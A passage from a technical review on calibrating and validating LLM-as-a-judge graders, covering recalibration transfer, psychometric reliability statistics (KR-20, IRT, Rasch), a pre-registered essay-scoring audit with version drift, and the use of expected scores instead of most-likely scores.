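| Temperature scaling | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Isotonic regression | One other domain | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt scaling | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, adjusted for a new base rate without labels | One other domain | +0.023 | 49% |
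| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the target | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 answers from the target | −0.136 | 12% |

Temperature scaling transferred best, probably because Platt scaling also adjusts to how common correct answers are in the source domain, which may differ in the target. In a fifth of the fits, the slope a fell almost to zero, so nearly every answer received the same probability. Labels from the target domain were more useful than labels from another domain, even with 16 of the former and 24 of the latter.

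These improvements provide little evidence about discrimination. The raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 gets on any set. Replacing every score with 0.5 would therefore have improved the average by 0.164, more than temperature scaling from another domain did and almost as much as temperature scaling with target labels. The judge models' average AUROC was only 0.61, and temperature scaling did not change it.

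A poor transfer can do more harm to a better judge model. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the raw Brier score was 0.299, and Platt scaling from another domain made it worse in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Platt scaling from another domain worsened its score by 0.052, while the version with 16 target labels improved it by the same amount and never made it worse.

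Afrin and Shihab also asked whether a developer could predict a bad transfer from the difference in accuracy between the two domains. That difference's correlation with the change from Platt scaling was only 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. An example shows why the difference in accuracy is not enough. Suppose half of the answers in the source domain score 0.25 and half score 0.75, and both scores are perfectly calibrated. In the target domain, the two scores are equally common, but 75% of the answers scoring 0.25 are correct, as are 25% of those scoring 0.75. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.5.

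No method can rule out such a reversal without labels from the target domain. Several more elaborate repairs also failed. One gave more weight to source questions that resembled target questions, but questions from different domains had so little in common that the weights were almost equal and the results matched those of ordinary Platt scaling.

Recalibration can also make decisions worse if the pass mark stays the same. When Afrin and Shihab accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average loss from the decisions. The scaling left the ranking largely intact but moved many scores below the pass mark.

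Results for single transfers in this audit are very noisy because each domain has only 24 test answers. The averages are more reliable, but they come from small judge models grading answers written by even smaller models.

### Small samples and changed base rates

Chance alone produces gaps between scores and frequencies. If a perfectly calibrated grader spread 200 outputs evenly over ten bins, its ECE would typically be about 0.07 instead of zero. Using more bins makes this error larger because each bin contains fewer outputs.

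Resolution has the same upward bias. Grader C's scores are random, but the share of good outputs still varies by chance among its ten scores, so its resolution averages about 0.011, seven times A's 0.0016. Random scores on three levels with A's counts would average about 0.0025, so A's result is no better than chance. A developer can check this for any grader by shuffling the gold labels many times and recalculating the resolution each time. The Brier score does not have this bias, because chance adds equally to reliability and resolution, and the two cancel.

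Recalibration can also fit noise. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which combines verdicts from several judge models, found that isotonic regression overfitted when the scores took only a few values. It recommends Platt scaling when labels are scarce. Grader B gave a 9 to only 35 outputs, all of them good, so isotonic regression assigns any output with a 9 a probability of 1 of being good. One poor output with a 9 would then have an infinite logarithmic score. Adding one imaginary good output and one imaginary poor output at each score would give a 9 the safer probability of 36/37, or 0.97.

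Like the trustworthiness of a YES, a recalibration rule depends on the base rate, even when it is based on plenty of labels. For Grader B, an 8 means a 54% chance of a good output when half of all outputs are good. In a new set where only 10% are good, the chance would be 12%, even if B separated good and poor outputs as well as before, so the rule's 54% would be far too high. Landesberg and Narayan measured this effect using a judge model to estimate how often the first response in a pair was better. The true figure was about 51%. The estimate was too low by 0.14 when the first response was better in 30% of the labelled pairs, and too high by 0.14 when it was better in 70%.

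An older method avoids the problem by calculating a model's share of correct answers, π, from its share of YES verdicts, which is f + π × (t − f). As before, t and f are the chances of a YES for correct and incorrect answers. Since they do not depend on the base rate, the method's average error stayed below 0.007 in the same test. Its estimates are less precise, however, because dividing by t − f, which was about 0.41 in this experiment, more than doubles any error in the share of YES verdicts. When the base rates did match, the typical error was 0.032, compared with 0.009 for recalibration.

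### Quality with more than two levels

A summary can be better or worse without being simply right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that reducing open-ended answers to correct and incorrect loses important differences. The reliability diagram still works if the vertical axis shows the average expert mark for each score. The developer can then check whether outputs with a recalibrated score of 3.5 average 3.5 from experts, although the mark of a single output is no longer a probability.

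Another approach matches the whole distribution of a judge model's ratings to that of human ratings. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) do this by converting each of the judge model's ratings to the human rating at the same percentile. If 20% of the judge model's ratings are 3 or lower and 20% of human ratings are 2 or lower, a 3 from the judge model becomes a 2. They compared 17 recalibration methods on five datasets with ratings from 1 to 5, using four judge models. Fourteen methods significantly improved on the raw ratings, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after recalibration.

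Matching the distributions uses no information about which outputs the human raters liked. After matching, even a random grader would have the same histogram as the human raters, so a good match doesn't show whether the grader separates good outputs from poor ones. A better test is the average distance between the grader's rating and the human rating of the same output, which Subasic and colleagues also report.

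Calibration can also blur distinctions between outputs when it pushes scores towards the end of the scale. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three judge models scored diagnoses more strictly than a panel of doctors. Isotonic regression removed the average difference by raising the scores, but the maximum was still 5, so the scores moved closer together. The judge models then agreed with each other much more. Some of this agreement would have appeared even if they had not recognised the same good diagnoses, because their scores now fell in the same narrow range.

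### Scores outside the labelled range

A recalibration rule is fitted only to scores that occur among the labelled outputs. Outside the range of those scores, isotonic regression extends the value at the nearest end. For Grader A, the lowest labelled score is 7, where 44% of outputs were good, so a new output with a score of 2 would also get a 0.44 estimated probability of being good. This could make a much worse AI model look only slightly worse.

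Landesberg and Narayan use two checks to detect this. The coverage check measures the share of new outputs that score outside the range of the labelled scores, with a suggested limit of 5%. If quality runs from 0 to 1, these outputs can shift the average by at most their own share, so 5% of them can cause an error of at most 0.05. The flat-boundary check measures the slope of the rule in the lowest and highest tenths of the labelled scores. If the rule is flat at either end, its output doesn't change with the score there, so it gives no guide to quality beyond that end of the range.

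If a new set fails both checks, Landesberg and Narayan advise against reporting average quality as an absolute number. The developer should report only rankings, with cautious limits on the possible values, until people have labelled outputs in the missing range.

Neither check needs new labels, but neither can detect a rule that has become wrong within the familiar range. To catch this, Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling 50 to 200 outputs from each new AI model and comparing their average quality with the average recalibrated score. In their experiment on 4,961 prompts, the rule came from one version of a Llama system. It passed the test for the same version run again, for one with different instructions and for a larger model. It failed for a version instructed to give unhelpful and confusing responses, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error did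 not change that version's place in the ranking, which was last.

A comparison of averages can miss errors that cancel each other out, for example if the rule is 0.2 too high for long responses and 0.2 too low for short ones. Landesberg and Narayan therefore suggest repeating the comparison within each tenth of the scores, and within groups of users where fairness matters.

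## Separating the grader's behaviour from the set of outputs it scored

A grader's test results depend partly on which outputs the test contains. Suppose a grader scores every output 1 point too high or 1 point too low, at random. A developer tests it on two sets of outputs. The first has equal numbers of outputs with true quality 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the second has equal numbers with true quality 5 and 6. To compute AUROC, the developer counts the better half of each set as good.

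| | Qualities 2, 4, 6 and 8 | Qualities 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true quality | 5 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the grader's errors | 1 | 1 |
| Reliability (share of score variance that comes from quality) | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.25/1.25 = 0.20 |
| Correlation of score with quality | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.75 |

The grader's errors are the same size on both sets, but on the set of similar outputs they are large compared with the differences in quality. Psychometricians call this effect range restriction. It could explain a gap between AUROCs measured on different sets, but not the gap between Grader A's 0.54 and Grader B's 0.82, because both graders scored the same 200 outputs.

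### Internal consistency on 210 constructed answers

Developers without gold labels sometimes borrow reliability statistics from educational testing. One of them, KR-20, applies to checklists of yes/no elements. With K elements, p for the share of outputs that the grader marks as satisfying an element, and s² for the variance of the total scores, it is:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × [ 1 − Σ p(1 − p) / s² ]

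If the elements are unrelated, the variance of the total scores, s², equals the sum of the element variances, and KR-20 is 0. If outputs that satisfy one element tend to satisfy the others, the totals spread out and KR-20 rises towards 1. A high value looks like a sign of a reliable grader.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested this reading on 210 constructed short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer contained a random selection of them, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. A missing claim was often replaced by a sentence on the same sub-topic that didn't make the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which claims each answer made and gave usable verdicts for 180 answers.

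KR-20 was 0.522 on the judge model's verdicts and 0.523 on the gold labels, so the judge model got almost the same coefficient as a perfect grader even though 4.7% of its verdicts were wrong. The value follows from how Zhu built the answers. About 55% of the claims were present, so the sum of the item variances in the formula is about 10 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 2.48. The true totals had a standard deviation of 2.16, or a variance of 4.67, which gives 10/9 × (1 − 2.48/4.67) = 0.52.

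The close match is partly a coincidence. If the judge model's errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. But the errors tended to cluster in the same answers, which spread out the totals and pushed KR-20 back up. Errors can therefore raise KR-20 as well as lower it.

Zhu also simulated sets in which the number of claims per answer varied to different degrees. The table shows the average KR-20 for graders with different error rates.

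| Share of claims that answers tend to contain | No errors | 4.7% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every answer | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 30% to 70% | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 20% to 80% | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 10% to 90% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

At the judge model's actual error rate, changing only the design of the output set can change KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A KR-20 of about 0.45 could come from a grader with a 10% error rate, or from one with a 20% error rate and a more varied set.

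Cronbach's alpha extends the same idea from yes/no elements to ratings. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) included it in an index of how well a benchmark works, and applied the index to four judge models on a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. As Zhu notes, using one benchmark for all the judge models keeps differences between sets out of the comparison. A judge model with a higher alpha is still not necessarily more accurate, because a mistake it repeats from question to question counts as consistency. Feuer and colleagues also checked whether the rubric's five criteria were distinct. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so the judge models hardly distinguished between criteria such as correctness and style.

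### Computing every statistic on the gold labels too

Zhu addresses this by calculating each statistic twice, once from the grader's verdicts and once from the gold labels. The second value is what an error-free grader would get on the same outputs. The table gives both values for an exam-style decision in which an answer passes if it makes at least five of the ten claims.

| Statistic | Judge model | Error-free grader |
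|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Dependability index | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston-Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Actual share of correct pass/fail decisions | 0.93 | 1 |

The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, though it can be mistaken for a share of correct decisions. Livingston-Lewis accuracy treats the ten claims as a sample from a much longer checklist and estimates how often the decision matches the one the answer would deserve on that longer checklist. A perfect grader gets only 0.78 on this measure because ten claims are a small sample. The judge model scores higher than the perfect grader on both statistics.

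With gold labels, a developer can also calculate two error rates that describe the grader directly. The false-accept rate, the share of missing claims that the grader marks as present, was 10.4% (95% interval 5.5 to 15.5%). The false-reject rate, the share of present claims that it marks as missing, was 0.1%. In one false accept, the grader marked a claim about an expansion valve as present in an answer about refrigerators that never mentioned a valve. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those lines might remove many of those errors.

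These two rates, like the chances of a YES for correct and incorrect answers, don't depend on the base rate, but they do depend on how hard the cases are. On an earlier, easier version of the set, judge models from the same family had correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 with the gold labels. Even on the harder version, the claims appeared word for word in the answers, so a realistic rubric would probably produce more errors. The share of correct pass/fail decisions falls from 0.93 to 0.80 if the 30 answers without usable verdicts count as errors.

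### The graded response model

Without gold labels, a developer can still learn something about a grader by changing it while keeping the outputs the same. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave seven judge models four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms for a few words. They analysed the scores with the graded response model from item response theory, which psychometricians developed to separate students' ability from the difficulty of exam questions. Here, the outputs take the place of students, and the versions of the prompt replace the exam questions.

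The model assumes that every output has a latent quality θ, an unobserved number that is the same for all versions of the prompt. Random noise is added to θ, and a series of thresholds β turns the result into a score. For each version of the prompt, the chance of a score of at least k is:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

The threshold βₖ is the latent quality at which an output has a 50% chance of scoring k or more. A more severe grader has higher thresholds. The discrimination parameter α is large when there is little noise. Suppose the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5, and two outputs have latent qualities of 1 and 0. If α is 2, their chances of scoring at least 4 are 73% and 27%. If α is 0.5, the chances are 56% and 44%, so the score is only weak evidence of which output is better.

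Despite its name, α does not show whether scores follow the gold labels. The statistical model infers latent quality, θ, from the judge model's own scores, so θ is whatever the scores from the four versions of the prompt have in common. If a judge model always gave longer answers higher scores, θ would measure length and α could still be high.

The discrimination parameter, α, also depends on the set of outputs. Latent quality has no natural unit, so Choi and colleagues assume that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a new set has half the true spread, the model rescales it to a standard deviation of 1. This doubles the noise relative to the new unit and halves α, although the grader has not changed.

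### A two-phase diagnosis of seven judge models

In the first phase, Choi and colleagues check consistency without human ratings. They calculate marginal reliability:

ρ = variance of the estimated θ / (variance of the estimated θ + average uncertainty of each estimate)

A value above 0.7 is acceptable. A second measure is how much the latent quality of outputs with the same score varies under each version of the prompt. The standard deviation of this figure across the four versions should be at most 10% of its mean.

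The second phase compares the judge model with human raters. One measure is the judge model's gap in latent quality between the highest-rated and lowest-rated outputs, divided by the human raters' gap. Another is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one distribution of latent quality would have to shift to become the other. This distance ignores which output has which quality, so a judge model that ranked the outputs in the opposite order to the human raters could have a distance of zero.

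No judge model met both first-phase standards on all 20 criteria, which covered summaries, chat replies, answers to user requests and generated images. The table shows the ranges across the seven models for some of these criteria.

| Criteria | Marginal reliability | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Four qualities of summaries | 0.55 to 0.94 | 0.40 to 0.75 |
| Understandability of chat replies | 0.34 to 0.53 | 0.25 to 0.38 |
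| Six measures of image quality | 0.80 to 0.96 | −0.25 to 0.22 |

On images, the judge models had high reliability but almost no agreement with people. They would still have failed the first phase because changes to the prompt affected their scores too much, but anyone looking only at reliability would have thought they were excellent graders.

Choi and colleagues treat a judge model as fundamentally incapable of judging if its marginal reliability is under 0.7. Zhu objects that marginal reliability is subject to range restriction, because it compares the spread of the outputs with the uncertainty about them. The grader in the first example would pass the cut-off on the varied set, where its reliability is 0.83, and fail on the similar set, where it is 0.20. Understandability is a yes/no criterion, and if nearly all of the chat replies are understandable, any grader has little variation to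 detect.

Another result from Choi and colleagues supports the objection. When they had the judge models rate the naturalness of chat replies on five levels instead of three, reliability rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95. The models and replies were the same, so a low value on the three-level scale could not have meant that a model was unable to judge the replies.

Much of the method is still useful without the cut-off. Differences between versions of the prompt are evidence about the judge model, because only the wording changes. Comparing reliability between judge models is also fair if they score the same outputs on the same scale. The developer should report the spread of the outputs next to any reliability figure. Human ratings or gold labels are still needed to check whether latent quality corresponds to the outputs' actual quality.

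Testing only a few wordings gives a rough estimate of how much wording matters. Zhu simulated studies with 210 outputs and three wordings for a judge model that always gave an output the same score under the same wording. The reliability of its scores under a single wording averaged 0.87, but was between 0.67 and 0.99 in 90% of the simulated studies.

### Twelve judge models and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring used more graders and a criterion that didn't come from the judge models. It was pre-registered, with hypotheses and decision rules fixed before data collection. All 12 judge models scored the 977 Brazilian essays, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English ones. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times. The API calls cost about $460.

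On the Brazilian essays, the graders' scores correlated with human scores at .47 to .56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at .50 and .53.

Because every judge model scored every Brazilian essay, Sunkavalli could split the variance of the scores into parts that KR-20 mixes together:

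| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Differences between topics | 3.5% |
| Severity of the judge models | 16.7% |
| Judge models reacting differently to particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| Differences between repeated scores | 7.8% |

The essay component includes any errors common to all 12 judge models, so it doesn't measure quality alone. Each component's share also depends on which essays are scored. Sunkavalli deliberately sampled essays from across the range of human scores, and a set of similar essays would have a smaller essay component and larger shares for the other components.

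The human scores also limit the correlations. Each Brazilian essay had only one combined human score, from websites where students submit practice essays. Each English essay had scores from two trained raters. Depending on the set, the best judge models had correlations of .51 to .69 with one rater, while the two raters had correlations of .62 to .77 with each other.

Severity sometimes varied with essay quality. On the Brazilian essays, the judge models averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below for the strongest fifth. Some of this is regression to the mean. Some of the essays with the highest human scores got them partly by luck, and any second rater would tend to score those lower. To check for this, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judge models' scores with those of the other human rater.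 The compression of the judge models' scores remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in one.

Two null results limit what can be concluded from these differences in severity. Sunkavalli predicted that correcting for severity would change how the judge models ranked by agreement with human scores. The correction produced 16 reversals in the ranking, but the largest involved a difference in agreement of only .029, and chance could produce reversals of up to .107. The test could therefore have missed real reversals smaller than about .11.

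The other null result concerned halo, the tendency of an overall impression to influence scores on separate criteria. Halo would also raise an internal-consistency coefficient, because it makes scores on the criteria rise and fall together. The pre-registered comparison, which used different essays and criteria for judge models and people, suggested slightly more halo in the judge models. When Sunkavalli repeated the comparison on the same English essays and criteria, no judge model showed more halo than the human rater who showed the most. Sunkavalli treats the question of whether judge models show more halo than people as unresolved.

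### Version changes and anchor essays

A new version of a judge model can change severity enough to look like a change in the outputs. All five version changes in the audit shifted the average score of the Brazilian essays by more than chance would explain:

| Change of version | Shift in points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
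| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that switched graders from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its average fall by 133 points even if its students wrote as well as before. The judge models ran on a hosted service, so part of a shift in scores could come from changes to the service rather than the model. Sonnet 4 has no English scores because it became unavailable during the study.

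Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's expectation that such drift would change severity but not agreement. Monitoring agreement can therefore reveal some version changes, but it doesn't show whether the new version is harsher or by how much.

Scoring the same essays with both versions is a more direct check. With 20 essays, a paired test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions required about 100 essays.

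If the essays also have human scores, they can serve as anchors for a simple form of recalibration. The developer subtracts the average human score on the anchor essays from the judge model's average, then subtracts this difference from the model's other scores. The table shows the typical error on other essays, averaged over the judge models.

| Correction | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
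| Offset from 10 anchor essays | 167 |
| Offset from 30 anchor essays | 162 |
| Offset from 100 anchor essays | 160 |
| Straight line fitted to 100 anchor essays | 154 |

Ten anchor essays were enough for most of the improvement. The remaining error comes from disagreement about individual essays, which an offset can't correct. The effect on pass/fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite at first wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged by their human scores. An offset from 100 anchor essays reduced this to 10%, but the share wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of decisions were still wrong.

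Anchors worked better for averages than for individual essays. With 100 anchor essays for each version, the false 133-point decline between the Sonnet versions almost disappeared. For a single developer with one group of anchors, the remaining error would usually be within 13 points.

### Repeated scoring

Asking a judge model to score the same output again tests its stability. The audit measured this as the dependability of an average over k scores:

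φ(k) = essay variance / (essay variance + repeat variance / k)

Nine of the 12 judge models reached a φ of .80 with a single score, and the other three needed two. The formula for φ has no term for severity. If a judge model scores every essay 189 points too low, the average of a hundred of its scores is still 189 points too low, even though φ is close to 1.

The audit also did not support the hypothesis that judge models would match human scores as closely as trained raters match each other. The judge models' errors were often larger than the differences between trained raters, and even the best judge model had a smaller error on only one of the four English sets.

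Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge model. Setting it to zero changed average severity by no more than 9 points. A developer can therefore make a grader look more reliable by lowering the temperature, without making its scores more accurate. In an earlier pilot by Zhu, a judge model scored 20 answers twice and gave each the same score both times. Its repeat reliability was 1, the maximum, but a grader that consistently gave wrong scores could achieve the same result.

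### Many-facet Rasch models

Cong and colleagues fitted a many-facet Rasch model to ratings of news summaries. The model places outputs, graders and criteria on one scale. Sunkavalli used the same kind of model.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used this to place language models on a scale set by people. Their data were 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions about hatefulness. For the main comparison, nine language models rated 70 of these comments, each of which had more than 200 human ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed comment hatefulness and question difficulty at the values estimated from people, then estimated each model's severity. A severe rater here is one that is less likely to call a given comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person.

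For questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds between ratings were out of order. When this happens, at least one middle rating is never the most likely one, however hateful the comment. Agreement between the models did not reveal this problem, because models can agree closely while using only part of the scale. On the violence question, agreement was fairly high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. This measure corrects for chance and equals 1 if all raters agree.

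Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed the order of the ten questions. Most models became more severe, and the change was statistically significant for four of the nine. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of giving the next more hateful rating fell by a factor of 1.84. A severity estimate therefore applies to a particular prompt. Similarly, in the audit, rewording the English rubric changed the order of the judge models considerably.

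Unlike the graded response model, a Rasch model has no discrimination parameter. It assumes that every grader responds equally strongly to quality, so a grader that ignores quality fits the model poorly. Cong and colleagues measured fit for each summary and criterion as the average gap between the ratings given and those the model predicted. They called a case hard for a group of raters if its gap was above that group's median.

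| Criterion | Hard for human raters | Hard for judge models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the source article | 51% | 75% |
| Coherence | 57% | 35% |
| Relevance | 43% | 42% |
| Fluency | 49% | 49% |

The judge models had more trouble than people did with factual consistency, but less with coherence. A developer could use such results to decide which cases people should review, although a large gap between two ratings doesn't show which one is wrong.

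High reliability in the fitted model can also be falsely reassuring. The estimates of summary quality had a reliability of 0.95 for the 17 judge models and 0.86 for the eight human raters, but the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.37. Having more raters raises reliability by making the estimates more precise. Errors that the judge models share also raise it, because the fitted model counts them as quality, just as repeated errors raised KR-20.

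### Bayesian regression models of graders

The regression models proposed by Dubois and colleagues can include any property of the grader or the output that might affect the score. They use thresholds like those of the graded response model and replace latent quality with a sum of effects:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × AI model

The grader variable is +1 for an automated grader and −1 for a person, so the difference in severity between them is 2β₁. Another variable records which of two AI models wrote the output. A single analysis can therefore compare the AI models and estimate the grader's severity. The Bayesian version gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which is useful when there are few human scores.

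These models can also show why graders disagree. In a simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha between people and automated graders was below zero, which suggests they hardly agreed. After Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average severity from the predicted scores, alpha rose substantially. Most of the disagreement had come from differences in severity, which are easier to correct than random scoring.

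Each additional question requires suitable data:

| Question | Effect to include | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the grader more severe than people? | Grader | Scores from both for the same outputs |
| Does it favour its own model family? | Grader combined with AI model | Outputs from several AI models, scored by graders from different families |
| Does it favour long answers? | Length | Answers of varied length, with human scores to account for quality |
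| Do graders disagree more on some questions? | Grader combined with question | Several answers to each question, scored by every grader |
| Does it separate good outputs from poor ones? | Grader combined with gold label | Gold labels for outputs that vary in quality |

Dubois and colleagues illustrate their method only with simulated data, and the last row extends it to the gold labels used here. Graders A and B have identical histograms, so a regression with only a grader effect would show no difference between them. Adding the gold label and letting its effect vary by grader would show that quality affects B's scores much more than A's.

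## Why scores bunch together and which changes restore the differences

Graders A and B each gave an 8 to 120 of their 200 outputs, so the reported scores don't distinguish those 120 from one another. But a judge model calculates a probability for every possible score before it reports one, and two outputs that both receive an 8 often have different probabilities. Part of the bunching therefore arises when the model reports a single score instead of the whole distribution, and a developer can undo that part without a new grader. The instructions, the scale and the model itself can also cause bunching.

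### From probabilities to one reported score

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. When a judge model reaches the place for the score, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, including "7", "8" and "9". There are three common ways to get a score from these probabilities. The first takes the most likely score, or mode. The second draws a score at random according to the probabilities. The third calculates the expected score, or mean, by multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results. Take two made-up answers:

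| | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Probability of 9 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 8 | 8.25 |
| Second answer | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 8 | 7.75 |

The answers tie if each gets its most likely score. If the judge model samples one score for each, the first answer scores higher 51% of the time, lower 12% of the time and the same 37% of the time. The first answer always ranks higher if we compare expected scores. The expected score preserves a difference already present in the judge model's score probabilities, but we need gold labels to tell whether the first answer is actually better.

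The graded response model used by Choi and colleagues helps explain why so many outputs have the same most likely score. Suppose a grader gives only scores of 7, 8 and 9, with thresholds of −1.5 for an 8 and 1.5 for a 9, and a discrimination parameter of 2. Outputs with latent qualities of −1, 0 and 1 then have a 72%, 91% and 72% chance of an 8, so 8 is the most likely score for all three. Their expected scores are 7.74, 8.00 and 8.26. The wide gap between the thresholds produces a tall peak at 8, even though the expected score still rises with quality.

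### The expected score against the most likely score

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the accuracy of judge models when their verdict is the expected value of the judgment distribution and when it is the most likely value. Four models judged pairs of answers from two collections of preferences, RewardBench and MT-Bench. They scored the answers separately from 1 to 9, scored both in one prompt, or named the better one, each with and without written reasoning. The expected value was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for separate scoring, with ties counted as half.

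| Judge model and method | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most likely score | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o, expected score | 88.0% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, most likely score | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, expected score | 79.3% | 72.7% |

Nearly all of the gain from using the expected score came from pairs where the most likely scores tied. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and the expected score was higher for the preferred answer in 72% of those. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking these ties adds 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 percentage points, close to the observed 4.0. Llama's scores tied in 35% of pairs, and the expected score was right in 69% of them, which adds 6.7 of the observed 7.1 points. Random tie-breaking would have added nothing, so the gain reflects better discrimination.

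By the same arithmetic, if finer scores put 72% of each grader's tied pairs in the right order and kept the order of all other pairs the same, Grader A's AUROC would rise from 0.54 to 0.64 and Grader B's from 0.82 to 0.90. If finer scores put only 50% of the tied pairs in the right order, neither AUROC would change.

The judge models in that experiment are old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, collected scores from small open judge models, including Qwen3.5-9B, and in most of the usable runs the expected score had a higher rank correlation with human labels than the most likely score did. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, used Qwen 3.6 35B to decide which of two robot videos showed more progress on a task. Accuracy was 70.8% with ordinary discrete scores and 87.4% with their method, although that method combines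 expected scores with a finer scale and eight repeated calls.

An example from Kwok and colleagues shows both the benefit and the drawback of breaking ties. Two AI agents had each rewritten a slow database query, but only one had properly checked that its new query gave the same results as the original. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the pair 100 times, with both agents' work in one prompt.

| Score | Correct agent ahead | Tie | Correct agent behind | Ties as half |
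|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56% |
| Expected, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69% |
| Expected, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77% |

The discrete scores usually tied, but they never ranked the outputs wrongly. Using the expected score eliminated ties but gave the wrong ranking in 31 runs. A developer who can send ties to a person might prefer the discrete score, while one who must choose automatically does better with the expected score.

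When an AI company doesn't reveal token probabilities, a developer can estimate the expected score by sampling the grader's score several times and averaging the results. For the first made-up answer, a single score has a standard deviation of 0.62, so the average of 16 calls would usually be within about 0.16 of the expected 8.25.

### Written reasoning before the score

Developers often ask a judge model to explain its reasoning before giving a score. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this narrows the model's probability distribution over possible scores. When GPT-4o scored single answers on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of this distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's range, or from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the 1–9 scale.

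The likely reason is that the model bases its score on the one explanation it has written. Suppose half of the explanations it might write lead to a 7 and half to a 9. Before writing one, it gives both scores equal probability, so the expected score is 8. Afterwards, it puts almost all the probability on the score that follows from that explanation. Averaging over many explanations would bring the expected score back to 8, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

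A narrower distribution did not always reduce accuracy much. GPT-4o's spread fell by more than half, but its accuracy fell only from 88.0% to 87.4% with the expected score and rose slightly with the most likely score. Llama's accuracy fell far more. Across all judge models, leaving out the reasoning improved results in 30 of the 40 cases that used expected scores. The exception was the format in which the judge names the better answer, where small models often needed the reasoning. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus-2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench.

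Later studies also find that the effect depends on the model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation and checked whether the judgements stayed consistent. Most models became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly.

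For models that reason by default, the practical choice is how much reasoning to allow. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs for classifying responses, using models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Lower reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency. But accuracy averaged 96.5%, which left little room for improvement, and a classification task doesn't show whether longer reasoning narrows the distribution of graded scores. The finding from GPT-4o therefore remains untested on current reasoning models.

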